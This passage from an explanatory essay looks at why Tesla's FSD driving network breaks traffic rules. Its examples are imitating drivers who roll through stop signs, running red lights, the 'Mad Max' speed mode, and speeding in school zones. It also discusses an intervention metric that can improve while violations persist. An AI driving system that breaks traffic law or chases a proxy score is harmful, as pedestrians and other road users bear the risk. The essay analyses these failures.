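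### Copying drivers who don't stop

In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive with version 12 of FSD, in which a neural network replaced nearly all of the hand-written driving code. Musk said that no line of code made the car stop at stop signs (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*). The network had learned from videos of human drivers. At one sign, the car slowed down but rolled over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk added that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

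Behaviour cloning reproduces habits about as often as the demonstrators show them, as it did with the bag of chips. If 0.5% of the recorded stops were full stops, the policy with the lowest loss would stop fully at one sign in 200. More recordings of the same drivers would only make the policy copy them more accurately.

But the 0.5% figure may count only drivers who come to a complete halt at *all* stop signs, which is how Notebookcheck reports the remark. If every driver stopped fully nine times in ten, the chance of stopping fully at all of 50 signs would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. A faithful copy of these drivers would still stop fully 90% of the time. Kothari's account gives no sample size or definition of a full stop, so we can't tell from the figure how often an imitator would break the rule.

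In a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reproduced in *Cars that learn from humans*, Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff explains that the company learned from human drivers only "when they handled a situation well". Human labellers assessed the videos, and Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023) reports that Musk advised them to look for high-quality driving. By early 2023, the project had analysed 10 million clips.

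Whether this selection removed rolling stops depends on what the labellers counted as handling a situation well. They could easily have accepted a smooth roll through an empty intersection. If they had rejected every incomplete stop, and only 0.5% of stops were complete, they would have kept 500 of every 100,000 stop-sign clips. In many of those 500, the driver probably stopped because somebody was crossing. A network trained on them could learn to stop for whoever is crossing instead of for the sign, and still roll through when the intersection is empty.

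Engineers could instead keep all the clips and give the full stops more weight. If 0.5% of the stops in the data are full, they would have to weight each full stop about 3,800 times as heavily as a rolling one to get a policy that stops fully 95% of the time. Musk's remark shows that Tesla intervened in the training somehow, but not whether it used weights, extra clips, a reward or something else.

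Musk also wanted the first slide of every meeting to show the latest figure for miles per intervention, which he compared to the score in a video game. The figure measures how often the supervising driver takes over. A driver who habitually rolls through stop signs has no reason to take over when the car does the same, and a pedestrian can't take over at all. Tesla's managers could therefore have seen the score improve steadily while the car kept breaking the rule. Tesla North's summary of Isaacson's account contains no evidence that Tesla trained the network directly on this number.

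Changing the rule could end the conflict. Teslarati, citing Isaacson, reported that US safety officials were studying whether to let self-driving cars copy human habits such as creeping at stop signs. Allowing this would suit most drivers, if Elluswamy was right about them, but pedestrians might disagree.

More recent test results suggest that FSD no longer copies ordinary drivers at stop signs, if it ever did. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, still describes the core of FSD as a neural network that imitates high-quality, safe human driving. From June to November 2025, Tesla's test drivers ran FSD on fixed routes in six European cities. A test counted as a failure if the driver had to take over to keep the car safe or legal. FSD passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 92.9%, compared with about 99% of all tests. If the test drivers took over at every rolling stop,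 FSD came to a full stop far more often than one time in 200.

Stop signs accounted for 1.2% of the tests but 8.4% of the failures. The car may still have been imitating drivers who roll through stop signs, or it may have failed to see the signs, and the published results don't show which. FSD did just as badly at staying out of bus lanes.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla cars using FSD. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) covers about 2.88 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires. The incidents injured 23 people and killed no one. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment and issued an FSD update that week.

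Most of the reports describe cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. In six cases, a car ran a red light and crashed into other vehicles, and four of those crashes injured people. By 3 December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under a standing federal order and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). We can't calculate a violation rate from these 80 reports, because nobody knows how many violations went unreported. The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek described it as one of three concurrent federal inquiries into FSD.

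Frequency-matching is a poor explanation here. Many drivers roll through stop signs, but few drive through red lights or into oncoming traffic, and Tesla's labellers would presumably have rejected clips of those who did. Some of the cars stopped completely at the red light before driving through it. Several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. That repetition suggests that something about the place caused the mistakes, perhaps the position of the lights, an error in the map, or a misleading cue such as cars in the next lane moving off.

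NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The data it requested would help distinguish between the possible causes.

| What the timeline might contain | Likely source of the violation | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The car classified a red light as green | Perception | Why it misread this light |
| Map data conflicted with what the cameras detected | Map, or the way the system resolves conflicts | Whether correcting the map would be enough |
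| The car classified the light correctly but planned to go | Planning | Whether training favoured going, left out the light or taught a misleading cue |
| The driver pressed the accelerator | Driver | Whether the car's display had misled the driver |

Only the third row points towards the training objective, and even then engineers could not identify the fault from the timeline alone. They would need to know what the network was trained on, or change one thing in the scene and see whether the plan changed. NHTSA also asked Tesla for its own assessment of the causes, due by 19 January 2026.

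In its investigation, NHTSA is focusing on supervising drivers and whether they had enough warning to intervene. Tesla classifies FSD as a system that requires constant attention, so the driver remains legally responsible. Some complainants said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. A driver waiting at a red light has little reason to expect the car to start moving.

### A setting for speed

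In October 2025, Tesla added a driving mode called "Mad Max" to FSD. According to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, the mode has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" mode. After some drivers reported on social media that the mode could exceed speed limits, NHTSA asked Tesla for information. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle.

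A driver who selects this mode has stated a preference, and the car may be satisfying it perfectly. Suppose the car drives at 45 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The driver saves 40 seconds per mile, but the car's braking distance is 2.25 times as long because it grows with the square of speed. A person stepping off the kerb bears much of that risk and can't change the setting. The rolling stop created the same kind of conflict, since drivers had to enable it themselves.

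The release note describes what the mode is supposed to do, but not how Tesla built it. Engineers could have raised a programmed speed cap, labelled the training clips by driving style, or given more reward for progress. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* cites reports of cars driving at least 15 mph over the limit and missing stop signs. It argues that because Tesla's cameras can read the signs, FSD must be "deliberately choosing to break the law". This doesn't follow, because a car can detect a sign without the sign affecting its plan, like the robot arms that registered a new request but carried out the old task.

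Tesla's intention is clearer for ordinary speeding. It has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match the surrounding traffic. It argues that the detected limit is sometimes wrong and that driving much more slowly than everyone else is risky. To support the request, it randomly selected 708 moments in Europe when FSD was exceeding the detected limit. It excluded those in slow traffic, and in 98% of the remaining 680, FSD was driving no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it.

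This is good evidence that FSD keeps pace with traffic, but the comparison measures FSD against other drivers, so it can still do well while speeding if they are all speeding too. Tesla also included only moments when another vehicle was travelling nearby in the same direction, so the sample can't show how fast FSD drives on an otherwise empty street, where a pedestrian might least expect a fast car.

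Tesla also reports that cars using FSD in North America had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features, depending on the type of road. If this difference is real, pedestrians benefit as well as drivers. But the company acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or driving difficulty, and that people choose when to switch FSD on. It warns against treating the difference as a causal estimate. Drivers were also supervising FSD, and they prevent some of its mistakes from becoming collisions.

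A low collision rate doesn't rule out frequent violations, since most rolling stops and speeding end without a crash. Tesla reports no collisions due to FSD in about a million miles in Europe with its own test drivers, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three collisions per million miles.

### School zones and school buses

Tesla's Robotaxis have no driver to hold responsible for their speed. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that the cars speed through active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and counts four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. The petition links to three social media videos. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation, which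 could lead to a recall.

Four incidents are too few to establish how the Robotaxis usually behave. FSD passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests in Europe, but those cars had a trained driver on board and drove on different roads. If the petition is right, the cars may have failed to read a sign, used the wrong hours for the reduced limit, or followed a policy of keeping up with traffic. Keeping up with traffic is hardest to defend in a school zone, because the lower limit exists to protect children on foot, and matching the speed of other cars does not make those children safer.

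Waymo has recalled its driving software because its robotaxis could pass stopped school buses. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, so that children can cross the road. Stopping delays the passenger, and a planner that doesn't account for the lights may handle the bus like any other stopped vehicle and drive round it.

The same illegal pass could happen because the car failed to detect the lights, because its policy had learned to go around stopped buses in general, or because its training score gave too much credit for progress, as PDMS can. A recall notice that described only the pass would not be enough to identify the cause. Engineers with access to the software could replay the scene with the lights on and off. If the plan never changed, they could check whether the network's internal features registered the lights. If the features did, perception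 would be a less likely cause. The engineers could then retrain the planner with more examples of school buses or with less reward for progress, and see which change made the car wait.
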